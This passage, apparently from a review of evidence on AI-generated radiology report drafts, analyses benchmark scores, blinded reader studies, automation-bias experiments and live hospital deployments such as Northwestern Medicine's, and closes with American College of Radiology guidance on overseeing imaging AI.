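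Scores on the benchmark also depend on who picks the images. Adding images that a radiologist had selected raised every model's score, by between 20% and 139%. When eight of the models received the complete scan as a video instead, all eight did worse than with the selected images, by 5% to 31%. Choosing the slice that shows the disease is part of making the diagnosis, and RadLE's first version also gave models slices that had already been chosen. The problem is smaller for chest X-rays, which usually consist of one or two images, than for CT or MRI.

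### How quickly the scores date

Wu and colleagues published in 2026, but their models included GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI had by then replaced. RadLE's early scores became outdated just as quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 got 1% in August 2025, and within a year another Claude model led version 2.0. GPT-5's 30% is not the current limit of what AI can do in radiology, because Gemini 3.0 Pro overtook it after 100 days. The 758 points are probably out of date as well, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models.

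Newer models are not always more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro still had the highest accuracy on version 2.0, ahead of models released after it. Scores can also vary within one product. GPT-5 scored 30% through its website and 25% to 26% through the developer interface, and Datta and colleagues warn that companies can change a public website's model without notice. A hospital therefore needs results for the version and settings it will use.

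### What a higher exam score leaves open

RadLE provides little evidence about chest X-ray drafts. Its first version had only 13 X-rays, counting all parts of the body, and only seven cases involving the heart or lungs. Every case had a diagnosis to find, so the exam couldn't measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy patient. Routine normal studies make up much of a radiologist's work. A model that raised a false alarm in one in ten of them would give radiologists a lot of extra checking, but this would not lower its RadLE score.

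The task is also much narrower than writing a report. For the man with cirrhosis, "right pneumothorax" might have been a complete exam answer, but his report also had to state that the air was new. RadLE's first version supplied no clinical history or prior studies, so a model could not have checked whether a finding was new.

Solving hard cases is weaker evidence that a model can manage easy ones than it is for a human candidate. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, compared how difficult the questions in Spain's entrance exams for specialist training were for people and for models. The best model configuration answered 94.8% correctly, but the correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order. These were general health exams, not radiology cases, but the result is a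 reason to test easy studies separately.

The same caution applies to exams that models pass. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, from Harrison.ai, says its model was the only one in its comparison to meet the pass standard of a simulated FRCR, the UK exam for radiologists. A doctor who passes the real exam has also spent years reporting under supervision. The company describes its work on confidence and explanations as support for future evaluation towards clinical use.

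The radiologists in RadLE were compared with the models but never worked with them, so the exam provides no evidence for claim 4, that a radiologist with drafts does at least as well as one without. A better model's remaining mistakes could be harder to catch. In the *Radiology* study that AuntMinnie reported, higher-quality explanations from the model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions and more likely to accept its wrong ones.

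## Reader studies: radiologists grade and use AI drafts

Reader studies of AI drafts use two designs. In a grading study, radiologists judge finished reports, often without knowing whether a model or a colleague wrote them. In a drafting study, radiologists write reports for past cases with and without AI text. Only drafting studies provide direct evidence on claim 4. Grading studies are more common, and they show how many errors a radiologist would have to find in a draft.

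### Radiologists accepted 70.5% of AI reports

Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, trained a model on 8.8 million chest X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. They tested it on 2,145 X-rays drawn from open datasets such as PadChest and MIMIC-CXR and from images held back from training. Four radiologists graded reports written by the model, by radiologists and by GPT-4Vision, an older general-purpose model. They accepted a report if they would have endorsed it as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of the radiologists' and 29.6% of GPT-4Vision's.

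These percentages are out of 8,580 gradings, four for each X-ray. (The abstract gives the model's total as 8,680, but its 6,047 accepted reports make up 70.5% only if the total is 8,580.) Four opinions on the same X-ray aren't independent, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 8,580 separate patients.

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review of 101 studies by Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), reports that graders marked false-positive findings in 11.3% of gradings for the model's reports and 9.7% for the radiologists'. They marked missed findings in 18.5% for the model's and 17.8% for the radiologists'. The model was slightly worse on both types of error, though these figures don't separate dangerous errors from trivial ones. The review's text misprints the count behind the 11.3% as 1,527 of 8,580,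 which is the radiologists' count of missed findings. Its summary table gives 971, which matches the percentage.

The graders nevertheless ranked the model's report first of the three 60.0% of the time, though a top-ranked report can still need correction. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* describes an X-ray for which the model reported a broken left collarbone that the radiologist's report didn't mention. Two of the three radiologists who set the reference standard confirmed the fracture. But the model's draft also reported a pneumothorax that none of the three saw, and mentioned a CT scan the model had never received.

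### Acceptance depends on the standard

Other grading studies use different standards. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) summarises one in which seven thoracic radiologists judged reports for 1,539 people, first allowing minor revisions and then allowing none. For *CXR-LLaVA*, radiologists sorted reports for 150 Indiana X-rays into four classes, from acceptable to unacceptable. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), one radiologist graded reports for 100 MIMIC-CXR cases, including drafts from a new model called ARIVE, without knowing the source of each report.

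The most detailed study is *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* by Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), who built a model called MAIRA-X at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Nine radiologists, three of them residents, graded original and AI reports for 600 patients without knowing which was which. Three of the nine graded each report.

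| Study | Acceptable unchanged: AI / radiologist | Acceptable with at most minor edits: AI / radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 70.5% / 73.3% | – |
| Sharma and colleagues (MAIRA-X) | 79.4% / 84.5% | – |
| Study summarised by ReachMD | 66.8% / 75.7% | 88.4% / 89.2% |
| *CXR-LLaVA* | 51.3% / 54.0% | 72.7% / 84.0% |
| ARIVE | – | 50% / 81% |

Counting reports that needed only minor edits as acceptable nearly closed the gap between AI and radiologists in the study that ReachMD summarises, but widened it for CXR-LLaVA. That model wrote almost as many flawless reports as the radiologists did, but 22.0% of its reports were unacceptable, compared with 12.0% of theirs. A hospital that looked only at the share of flawless reports would miss this difference.

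In *Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*, Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues tested CXRMate-2, a model they developed. They showed three consultant radiologists two reports for each of 120 X-rays, one generated and one written by a radiologist, without saying which was which. They called a generated report acceptable if the reader preferred it or had no preference, which happened in 43% of 360 comparisons. Readers tended to prefer radiologists' reports for missing fewer findings and including fewer wrong ones, and generated reports for being easier to read. The abstract gives no count of clinically significant errors.

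Some grading studies are too small to show much about safety. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), six physicians compared generated and original reports for ten MIMIC-CXR images and found them "clinically comparable". Even if none of the ten generated reports had contained a serious error, the true rate of such errors could have been as high as 26%. Results for chest X-rays also may not apply to other scans. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a blinded test on MRI scans of the lower back, a board-certified radiologist gave the generated conclusions a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the radiologists' conclusions.

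### Clinically significant errors on both sides

Sharma and colleagues defined a critical error as one that the treating doctor needs to know about and that could affect safety or care. Graders found at least one critical error in 4.6% of the MAIRA-X reports and 3.0% of the originals. Sharma and colleagues call these rates comparable, but the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0057).

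The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case that anyone had flagged as critical and decided by majority. The rates fell to 3.1% for MAIRA-X and 1.2% for the original reports, or about 19 and 7 reports out of 600. The model's rate was now more than twice the radiologists', up from about one and a half times. Missing findings made up much of the gap before this review. At least one whole sentence was missing from 12.7% of the AI reports and 8.0% of the originals, while errors within sentences were almost equally common in both. The test X-rays came from the clinic that supplied the training data, so the result is internal validation.

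An older study, of Google's Flamingo-CXR model, found serious errors far more often. Its main results appeared in 2024 in *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, by Tanno, Barrett and colleagues. At least half of the graders judged the AI report equivalent to or better than the radiologist's in 77.7% of 300 cases from India and 56.1% of 303 from MIMIC-CXR. In the Indian cases, both reports had a clinically significant error 24.8% of the time, only the AI report did 22.8% of the time, and only the radiologist's did 14.0% of the time. In total, 47.6% of AI reports and 38.8% of radiologists' reports had such an error, so a report that graders judge equivalent or better can still contain one.

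For UniRG-CXR, the Microsoft model that led on ReXrank's private test set, Liu and colleagues recruited four board-certified radiologists from the United States, Canada and India. The radiologists saw the current and previous X-rays from CheXpert Plus and counted clinically significant errors in reports from four models:

| Model | False findings per report | Omissions per report |
|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 0.29 | 0.88 |
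| MedVersa | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedGemma | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR did best on both measures, so the radiologists' judgement supports its lead on automatic scores. But it left out three times as many significant findings as it got wrong, and the radiologists didn't grade any human-written reports for comparison. All eight averages are multiples of 1/120, so each model probably received 120 gradings. If all four radiologists graded every case, that would be only 30 X-rays.

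The rate of nearly one significant omission per report is also hard to reconcile with the low rates for MAIRA-X, perhaps because the graders counted different things. One printed UniRG-CXR draft, for an elderly man who might have inhaled food or fluid, mentions only a small right effusion and an opacity in the right lung. The grader's list of omissions includes a left effusion, an enlarged heart and a feeding tube, but also the normal finding "No pneumothorax". Error rates from different reader studies should not be compared without checking what each study counted as an error.

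### One reader's error is another's acceptable report

Graders often disagree about the same report. In a study by Nicolson and colleagues, all three readers gave the same verdict on only 36% of X-rays. Their agreement score was 0.128, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The MAIRA-X study shows what this means for checking a draft. Graders marked 369 sentences or omissions for correction in the AI reports, but only 74 of these corrections came from more than one of the three graders. Suppose that all 369 were real errors, and that each grader had the same chance q of noticing each one. Of the errors that anyone noticed, the share noticed by exactly one grader would be:

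3q(1 − q)² / (1 − (1 − q)³)

This equals the study's 80% when q is about 19%, which would mean that each grader overlooked about four in five of the errors.

That is almost certainly too pessimistic, because some corrections were matters of opinion, and a grader who didn't make one of those hadn't missed an error. In one case, two graders placed the tip of a catheter in two different veins, and the third accepted the draft's description. But the calculation also counts two graders as agreeing if they changed the same sentence in different ways. These radiologists had only to find errors, and their lists were still largely different. A hospital where one radiologist checks each draft should expect some errors to get through.

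### Working from a draft

In a second study, led by Hong, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays from PadChest with and without AI drafts. With drafts, average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and report quality scores rose, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*.

AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that the radiologists also found more abnormalities with AI drafts. Their sensitivity for pleural abnormalities rose from 77.7% to 87.4%, which means catching about ten more in every 100 patients who have one. Their sensitivity for a widened outline of the heart and surrounding structures rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. This is the best evidence here for claim 4, but an accompanying editorial noted that the tool considers only single X-rays, so it can't compare them with earlier ones.

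A smaller experiment tested suggestions instead of full drafts. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reported 50 MIMIC-CXR cases twice, once with a model's help. The software first proposed a list of findings. As the radiologist typed, it suggested the next few words in grey. The radiologist could press Tab to accept them or keep typing to ignore them. The software showed a suggestion only when the model gave those words a probability above 50%.

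Average writing time fell by 7.8%, from 114 to 105 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). One radiologist was 27% faster, one 11% faster and one 9% slower. The radiologist who was slower still gave the tool 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed, which is a reason to measure time instead of asking about it. Writing time counted only the period from the first keystroke to the last, so it left out any time spent looking at the X-ray before typing.

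Pellegrini and colleagues report a larger time saving, 18.3%, for "complex" reports. But they defined complexity by how long each report took without AI, so this group includes reports that were slow by chance, perhaps because the radiologist paused. Those reports would tend to go faster on another attempt, with or without AI. The simpler reports took 12.7% longer with AI. This difference was not statistically significant, and the same effect could explain it too.

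Quality is harder to judge from this experiment, because the team measured it only by comparing the reports with the MIMIC-CXR originals. When radiologists had the model's suggestions, their wording was slightly closer to the originals, but agreement on findings did not improve (CheXbert F1 was 0.37 with suggestions and 0.40 without). The model was trained on similar reports, so its suggestions may have changed the radiologists' phrasing without helping them see more in the images.

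Huang, Zhu and Ni describe a study in which AI drafts slowed radiologists down. A model drafted the Impression from findings the radiologist had already written. The radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing these drafts, compared with 12.2 seconds in the baseline condition, and changed about twice as many words. In another study, though, AI help cut the reading time for brain MRI scans from 61 to 53 seconds.

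The Flamingo-CXR team also tested drafts that radiologists had revised. Other radiologists, who didn't know which reports were which, compared these with reports that experts had written alone. In the preprint, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, at least one of two graders considered the revised draft equivalent or better in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the MIMIC-CXR cases. This criterion is easy to meet, because if each grader had tossed a coin, at least one would have favoured the draft in 75% of cases.

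### Experiments with planted errors

A real model's mistakes are too varied and often too rare to show how readers respond to them. Some researchers therefore plant wrong suggestions, so they know which ones the reader should reject.

In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image is. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

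Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but after a wrong suggestion even the very experienced radiologists chose a wrong category more often than the right one.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did a similar experiment with chest X-rays. Six radiologists decided whether each of 90 patients needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. They did this first without AI, then again in later sessions with fake AI results, 12 of which were wrong. Four of the wrong results called an X-ray with a suspicious finding normal. The radiologists missed such findings 2.7% of the time without AI and 33.0% of the time when given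 these false results. Four X-rays are too few for an exact rate, but the same radiologists read the same images both times.

The size of this effect depended on how the software presented its results. When it also drew a box around any region it flagged as suspicious, the miss rate was 20.7%. Perhaps a missing box is less persuasive than a written verdict of "normal", or the boxes on other X-rays led readers to look more carefully.

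Both experiments used a single rating or verdict. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the task of checking a report. GPT-4 wrote simulated drafts, and the team put one to three errors into half of them. Three radiologists edited either a draft or a standard template. Working from drafts reduced the average time per report from 573 to 435 seconds, with no significant difference in clinically significant errors.

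This is encouraging, and it shows that the effect in the earlier experiments may not fully apply when radiologists edit a whole report. But a study with only three readers could easily miss a moderate increase in errors. The result also averages over good and faulty drafts, so benefits from the good drafts could hide harm from the faulty ones. A study of automation bias should compare only the reports edited from faulty drafts with unaided reports on the same cases.

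### How a draft can anchor its reader

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point even after seeing evidence against it. Without a draft, a radiologist forms an impression of the X-ray before describing it. A radiologist who first reads "no pneumothorax" in a draft already expects not to find one when they look at the edge of the lung, where a small pneumothorax may show only as a faint line. If the line could also be a fold of skin, they may decide that it is one because of the draft.

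Editing also takes effort, whereas accepting a sentence takes none. To change a sentence, the radiologist has to notice a problem, decide that their own view is more reliable than the model's, and rewrite the text. In borderline cases, this makes them more likely to leave the draft unchanged, which seems more reasonable the more often the model has been right before.

If a draft wrongly reports a fracture of the left sixth rib, the radiologist can look at that rib and reject the claim. To notice a fracture that the draft omits, the radiologist has to search the whole image as if there were no draft, which takes most of the time the draft was meant to save. A radiologist who only checks each sentence against the X-ray can sign a report that is accurate in every sentence but omits a tumour.

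An explicit negative such as "no pneumothorax" falls in between. The reader learns where to look, but also reads that there is nothing to see. Forming an opinion before opening the draft would protect against both problems but, as Habli and colleagues argued about medical AI generally, a clinician who does this gains little from the machine.

These differences make the high omission counts in the grading studies more worrying than the totals suggest. Omissions were the most common serious errors in UniRG-CXR's drafts, and they are also the errors that readers are least likely to correct.

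### Does a radiologist's check make errors harmless?

A radiologist must sign each draft before it reaches the treating doctor. This check reduces the number of errors, but those that remain can still do harm. The planted-error experiments show that readers fail to correct many wrong suggestions, and the MAIRA-X graders overlooked many of the errors that their colleagues marked.

A better argument for drafting is that radiologists also miss things on their own. In the study that ReachMD summarises, AI reports identified 81.2% of abnormalities that needed further attention, compared with 59.4% for radiologists' reports. The AI reports also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 81.0% compared with 93.6%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the AI reports would find about 22 more of them and wrongly flag about 113 more patients without one. A radiologist who could keep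 most of the extra findings and reject most of the false alarms would do better than either the AI or a radiologist alone. The gains in Hong's drafting study suggest that this is possible.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose 1,000 patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist working alone would report it in 800 of them. The model's drafts include it for 830 patients, but the radiologist wrongly deletes it from 17 of those drafts. For the 170 patients whose drafts omit it, the radiologist is less alert than usual and adds it for only half, or 85. The final reports then include the finding for 898 patients, so the drafts reduce the number of misses from 200 to 102.

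The drafts omitted the finding for 170 patients. If their X-rays were no harder than the others, the radiologist would have caught the finding in 136 of these patients without a draft, but caught it in 85 with one. About 50 people would be worse off because of the draft, even though the group as a whole is much better off. In practice the difference might be smaller, because a model probably tends to omit findings that are hard for radiologists too.

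A hospital may well accept this exchange, as it accepts side effects from a useful drug, but it should do so knowingly. An average improvement in sensitivity supports claim 4 for patients as a group, but doesn't show that radiologists catch the draft's mistakes. To test that, researchers need to report readers' performance separately for cases where the draft was wrong and, within those, for cases where it left something out.

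### What happens outside the reading room experiment

Reader studies could make a radiologist's check of an AI draft look better or worse than it is in practice. Participants usually work through a set of cases with nothing else to do, while radiologists in a hospital are interrupted by phone calls and surgeons' questions and have dozens of other X-rays waiting. Checking for omissions takes time and attention, so it is probably the first thing to suffer under that pressure. But a draft might also help most in these conditions, by reminding a tired radiologist of something they would otherwise have forgotten to mention.

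Disease is also much more common in most of these experiments than in routine work. Of the 554 cases in the Flamingo-CXR preprint, 472 were abnormal. In the main part of the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Readers who meet an error every few cases have a reason to stay alert. At the consensus rate for MAIRA-X, a radiologist would see about 31 drafts without a critical error for every draft with one, and errors would be rarer still with a better model. It is hard to keep looking for mistakes that rarely appear, so a reader study with frequent errors may overstate how many a radiologist would catch after months of use.

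The participants also know that nothing they write will affect a patient, so some may take less care than usual. Others may take more because they know researchers will examine their work. Neither grading studies nor drafting studies follow patients afterwards, so a missed pneumothorax counts as one error whether it would have healed by itself or collapsed the lung that night.

Huang, Zhu and Ni judged none of the 101 studies they reviewed to be at low risk of bias, and rated the certainty of the evidence on errors and workload as very low. Only five studies were prospective or took place in clinical practice. In all 68 technical studies, they had high or serious concerns about how researchers had handled failed drafts. If a team leaves out cases where the software produced no usable draft, the remaining drafts will look better than those a hospital would get.

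## Northwestern Medicine: AI drafts in live hospital use

From November 2023 to April 2024, radiologists at Northwestern Medicine wrote reports in routine care by editing AI drafts. Huang and colleagues published the results in June 2025. As far as they knew, nobody had previously evaluated a generative model prospectively (collecting data as care happened) in a working radiology department. Their study bears on claim 4, that a radiologist with drafts does at least as well as one without, and gives early evidence on claim 5, that patients are not harmed in routine use.

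### A small model inside the hospital's software

The model has 211 million parameters, 86 million in the image encoder and 125 million in the text decoder. MedGemma-4B has about 19 times as many. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) says that the engineers used the health system's own clinical data instead of adapting a large internet-trained model. It quotes first author Jonathan Huang as saying, "There is no need for health systems to rely on tech giants".

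Training on local reports helps a model learn the hospital's patients, equipment and house style. But the live study took place where the training data came from, so it offers little evidence for claim 3, that results hold at other hospitals.

When a technician finishes an X-ray, a server receives the images and clinical details from Epic, the hospital's record system. The model writes a draft report in a median of 3 seconds. The draft is then available as a template in PowerScribe, the dictation software the radiologists already used. A radiologist who selects the template checks the text, edits it and signs the report. The server logs the draft, the final report and the time taken.

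The logs show that radiologists edited the drafts heavily. The words they changed, added or deleted came to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other parts of the body. Radiologists clearly read at least some drafts before signing, but these figures don't show how many of the model's errors they caught, because a change of phrasing counts as much as a change of diagnosis.

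### Half a minute per report

Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 readings that used an AI draft with 11,980 earlier readings, the last ones each radiologist had completed before first using the model. Both sets had the same mix of chest and other X-rays. Mean documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds.

The published margin of error on the 29.4-second saving is 21.5 seconds either way, so the true saving could be from about 8 to 51 seconds. The paper reports a total saving of "over 63" hours, but 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 readings comes to about 98 hours. A total of 98 hours also fits the paper's estimate that the work would take 67 shifts instead of 79.

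The team also followed radiologists in the same departments who didn't use the model. Their speed didn't clearly change, which makes a hospital-wide cause, such as an upgrade to the dictation software, less likely.

However, the readings were not randomised. The draft was an optional template, and radiologists may have chosen it more often for straightforward X-rays. The earlier readings were consecutive, so they involved no such choice. Comparing only chest X-rays would not correct for this, and it could account for some of the half-minute difference.

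The analysis also covered a limited group of users. The hospital was introducing the model in phases, and the analysis included only radiologists who had used it for at least ten readings without a trainee. Twelve of them read the chest X-rays. Their median was 202 readings, but the total was 9,791, so the busier six must have done more than 85% of them. The time saving remained when any one radiologist was left out, but people who use a new tool often may gain more from it than colleagues who avoid it. Northwestern Medicine also reports that some radiologists gained more than the average.

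### What 17 corrections against 16 can show

An addendum is text that a radiologist adds to a report after signing it, in this case to correct an error. There were 17 among the reports written with drafts and 16 among the earlier ones. The similarity looks reassuring, but both counts are small. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is:

(17/16) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/17 + 1/16))

The interval for the ratio of correction rates runs from 0.54 to 2.10, so the result is compatible with drafts that roughly halve the rate of corrections and with drafts that double it. To rule out an increase of more than 25%, a hospital would need about 154 corrections in each group, even if the two rates turned out exactly equal. That would take roughly 115,000 readings with drafts and as many without.

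Addenda also reflect only errors that somebody noticed. In the MAIRA-X study, senior radiologists found a critical error in 1.2% of ordinary reports, about nine times the rate of addenda at Northwestern. The hospitals and definitions differ, but the gap suggests many serious errors never lead to a correction. A finding missing from both the draft and the signed report may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse or has another scan.

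In the team's peer review, radiologists graded 800 reports, half of them written with AI drafts, without knowing which were which or who had signed them. The four-point scale distinguished disagreements about critical findings, which would change the patient's immediate care, from less serious ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.41), and neither did the types of error, including omissions. The reviewers were unanimous on 61.4% of the reports.

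This is fair evidence against a large general decline in quality, but much weaker evidence about rare, dangerous errors. If 1.2% of reports written without drafts contained a critical error, a group of 400 would have about five. Doubling that rate would add only about five more, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. A finding of "no significant difference" also does not show that the groups are equivalent. To show that, the researchers would have to decide how large a difference is acceptable and rule out anything larger.

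The people who built the model also led its evaluation. Huang and colleagues disclose that several of them have patents pending and that the senior author has patents licensed to Northwestern Medicine. A replication by an outside team at another hospital would be stronger evidence.

### Looking for urgent pneumothoraxes

In the shadow deployment, from February to April 2024, software searched the drafts for pneumothoraxes that needed immediate attention. It was meant to skip small ones and those that doctors would expect, such as in patients who had just had chest surgery.

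The software flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, about one a day. Of these, 56 showed a true pneumothorax, including 24 of the 33 that were urgent and unexpected. That is a sensitivity of 72.7% for urgent, unexpected cases, but with only 33 of them, the 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 85%. Huang and colleagues cite sensitivities of 63% to 90% for commercial pneumothorax detectors, so the result can't show whether searching drafts works better or worse. Drafts have the advantage that they can mention severity or a chest tube, which helps the software avoid alerts about cases the doctors already know of.

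In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the model had written that there was no significant pneumothorax. A radiologist editing that draft would have had to overrule it based on an unclear image, and automation bias is likely to matter most in such cases.

Hiding the alerts protected patients from the consequences of false alarms. It also kept the alerts from influencing the radiology reports used to score them. The AI may still have influenced some of those reports, because some radiologists were using its drafts during the same months. If a radiologist accepted a false "no pneumothorax" in a draft, the missed case would count as a correct negative.

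Hiding a correct alert can also delay care. Huang and colleagues describe two patients whose pneumothorax the system had identified. One patient, with a large pneumothorax, went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The other was in hospital for suspected pneumonia, and the care team noticed the pneumothorax only when the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray.

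Flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The gap shows how much time an alert could save, but the study couldn't measure the actual saving because nobody received the alerts.

### Errors caused by late data

Thirty flags matched cases in which a radiologist called the treating team. Huang and colleagues later found that six of these flags did not meet the system's criteria. The patient's location and earlier scan reports had reached the electronic record too late for the software to use.

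After chest surgery, a small pneumothorax (air around the lung) is expected, and the surgeons watch for it. If the X-ray reaches the server before the patient's record shows the surgery, the software treats the pneumothorax as unexpected and sends an urgent flag, even though the model may have read the image correctly.

Tests on an open dataset would not reveal this error, because researchers download each case after its information has arrived and usually give the model everything it needs at once. In a hospital, the order in which information arrives can change the output. A draft could be affected in the same way if an earlier X-ray arrived late from another hospital, because the model would have nothing to compare with the new one. A more accurate model would not solve this, but waiting might. Even with a five-minute delay, most flags would come well before the median phone call, though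 five minutes may not be long enough for the record to update.

These six early flags did no apparent harm, because the radiologists called about those patients anyway. Out-of-date information could also make software suppress a necessary alert, which would be more dangerous.

### Triaged worklists in Singapore

A later study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), reports a much larger gain in speed. It timed eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital on 1,054 chest X-rays. A commercial classifier looked for ten findings and moved urgent X-rays up the worklist. The reporting software showed each finding as a tag with a heat map and a probability. The radiologist accepted or rejected each tag, and the software put the accepted ones into a structured template. No large multimodal model wrote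 a draft, so the results apply only loosely to systems like Northwestern's.

Median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays that the classifier rated normal, it fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds.

All the radiologists reported the X-rays without AI first, then reported the same X-rays with AI four weeks later. They may have remembered some of the X-rays, and they presumably had less responsibility the second time because each patient already had a report. Different software timed the two sessions, and everyone had to use the AI tool in the second. If half the radiologists had started with AI, the team could have separated the effect of AI from the effect of seeing an X-ray again.

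The headline result, a fall in mean turnaround time from 876 to 82 minutes, is even harder to interpret. Turnaround was measured from when the radiologist's session began, not from when the patient had the X-ray. If eight radiologists split the 1,054 X-rays evenly, each would have about 132. At 2 minutes per X-ray, a radiologist could read that share in under four and a half hours, yet the mean turnaround without AI was more than fourteen hours. Much of that time must have gone on something other than reading these X-rays, such as breaks or other work. Sridharan and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a patient's waiting time.

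They also counted how often radiologists changed the classifier's findings. Radiologists removed at least one finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues reasonably see the removals as evidence of active checking. Additions may be rare because the classifier missed very little, or because the radiologists stopped looking for what it missed. The second possibility is worth testing because radiologists spent twelve seconds on a "normal" X-ray. The team could have compared each report with the one the same radiologist had written without AI, but it did not assess accuracy.

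### Later studies of drafting

Northwestern has since tried AI drafts for CT. Carey (2025), in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, previewed a conference presentation on 52,230 scans of the brain, chest, abdomen and other areas. The drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, with no difference in the rate of addenda. This extends the time result to longer reports, but it was another before-and-after comparison, so doubts remain about which scans radiologists chose to read with a draft.

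*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design at three hospitals in China. It compared two groups of junior radiologists, one working with AI drafts and the other without. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group reported the X-ray. A senior radiologist then reviewed and revised the reports before one went to the treating doctors.

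The model, Janus-Pro-CXR, has 1 billion parameters. Its developers trained it first on 384,208 images from two open datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, and then on 11,156 images from 27 Chinese hospitals. The evidence about its use came from new patients.

Drafts reduced the average time by 27.0 seconds (95% interval 19.2 to 34.8), from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds. This is close to Northwestern's 29.4 seconds, and easier cases can't explain the reduction in this study because both groups read the same X-rays. Part of it could still be due to one group of radiologists working faster than the other. The average quality score also rose, from 4.12 to 4.36. Together, the two studies make a saving of about half a minute per X-ray fairly credible.

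The effect on diagnosis is less clear. Radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% of the same patients for radiologists without drafts, a difference of about 48 diagnoses. The drafts probably caused many of the extra diagnoses, although one group may also have diagnosed pneumonia more readily than the other. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI made junior radiologists confident enough to turn a tentative diagnosis into a definite one. A definite diagnosis helps patients if it is right but can lead to needless antibiotics if it is wrong. A CT scan or later follow-up could have shown which diagnoses were correct, but the main comparison relied on experts' ratings of the reports.

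The trial also excluded patients who had earlier chest X-rays or needed a comparison with one. This removed the cases in which a model can miss a change or report one that didn't happen. At Northwestern, the model could use a prior study. The senior radiologist's check makes the Chinese system safer for patients, but the trial's result may not apply where only one person reviews a draft before it goes out.

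### What hospitals are now advised to do

In May 2026, the American College of Radiology's governing council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, the first professional guidance of its kind, according to the College's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. The College wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). One reason for the guidance is that AI does not necessarily perform in a practice as it did in testing before sale, the College's Christoph Wald told Fornell in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*.

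The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* recommends that a practice set up a group to oversee its AI tools, including at least one doctor who specialises in imaging. It also recommends that a tool's developers not take part in decisions about deploying it, which matters for a hospital that builds its own model, as Northwestern did. Locally built and generative models should get additional oversight, possibly including an ethics board's review and more monitoring.

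Before full use, the practice should test the model on its own data, covering different machines, protocols and levels of image quality, and decide in advance what result it will accept. In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration, the American College of Radiology (2025) described how some institutions do this over three to six months. They first test the model on cases with known answers, away from patient care. A small group of users then tries it in routine care, and the hospital releases it to everyone only if the results and the users' experience are good.

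A six-month live trial at one hospital cannot establish how well the model performs on rare emergencies. Northwestern recorded 33 urgent, unexpected pneumothoraxes in 80 days across 12 hospitals, or about six per hospital in six months. If the model caught all six, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 61%. The first phase therefore needs past cases selected to include many pneumothoraxes. The live phase is better suited to finding problems such as missing records and slow connections.

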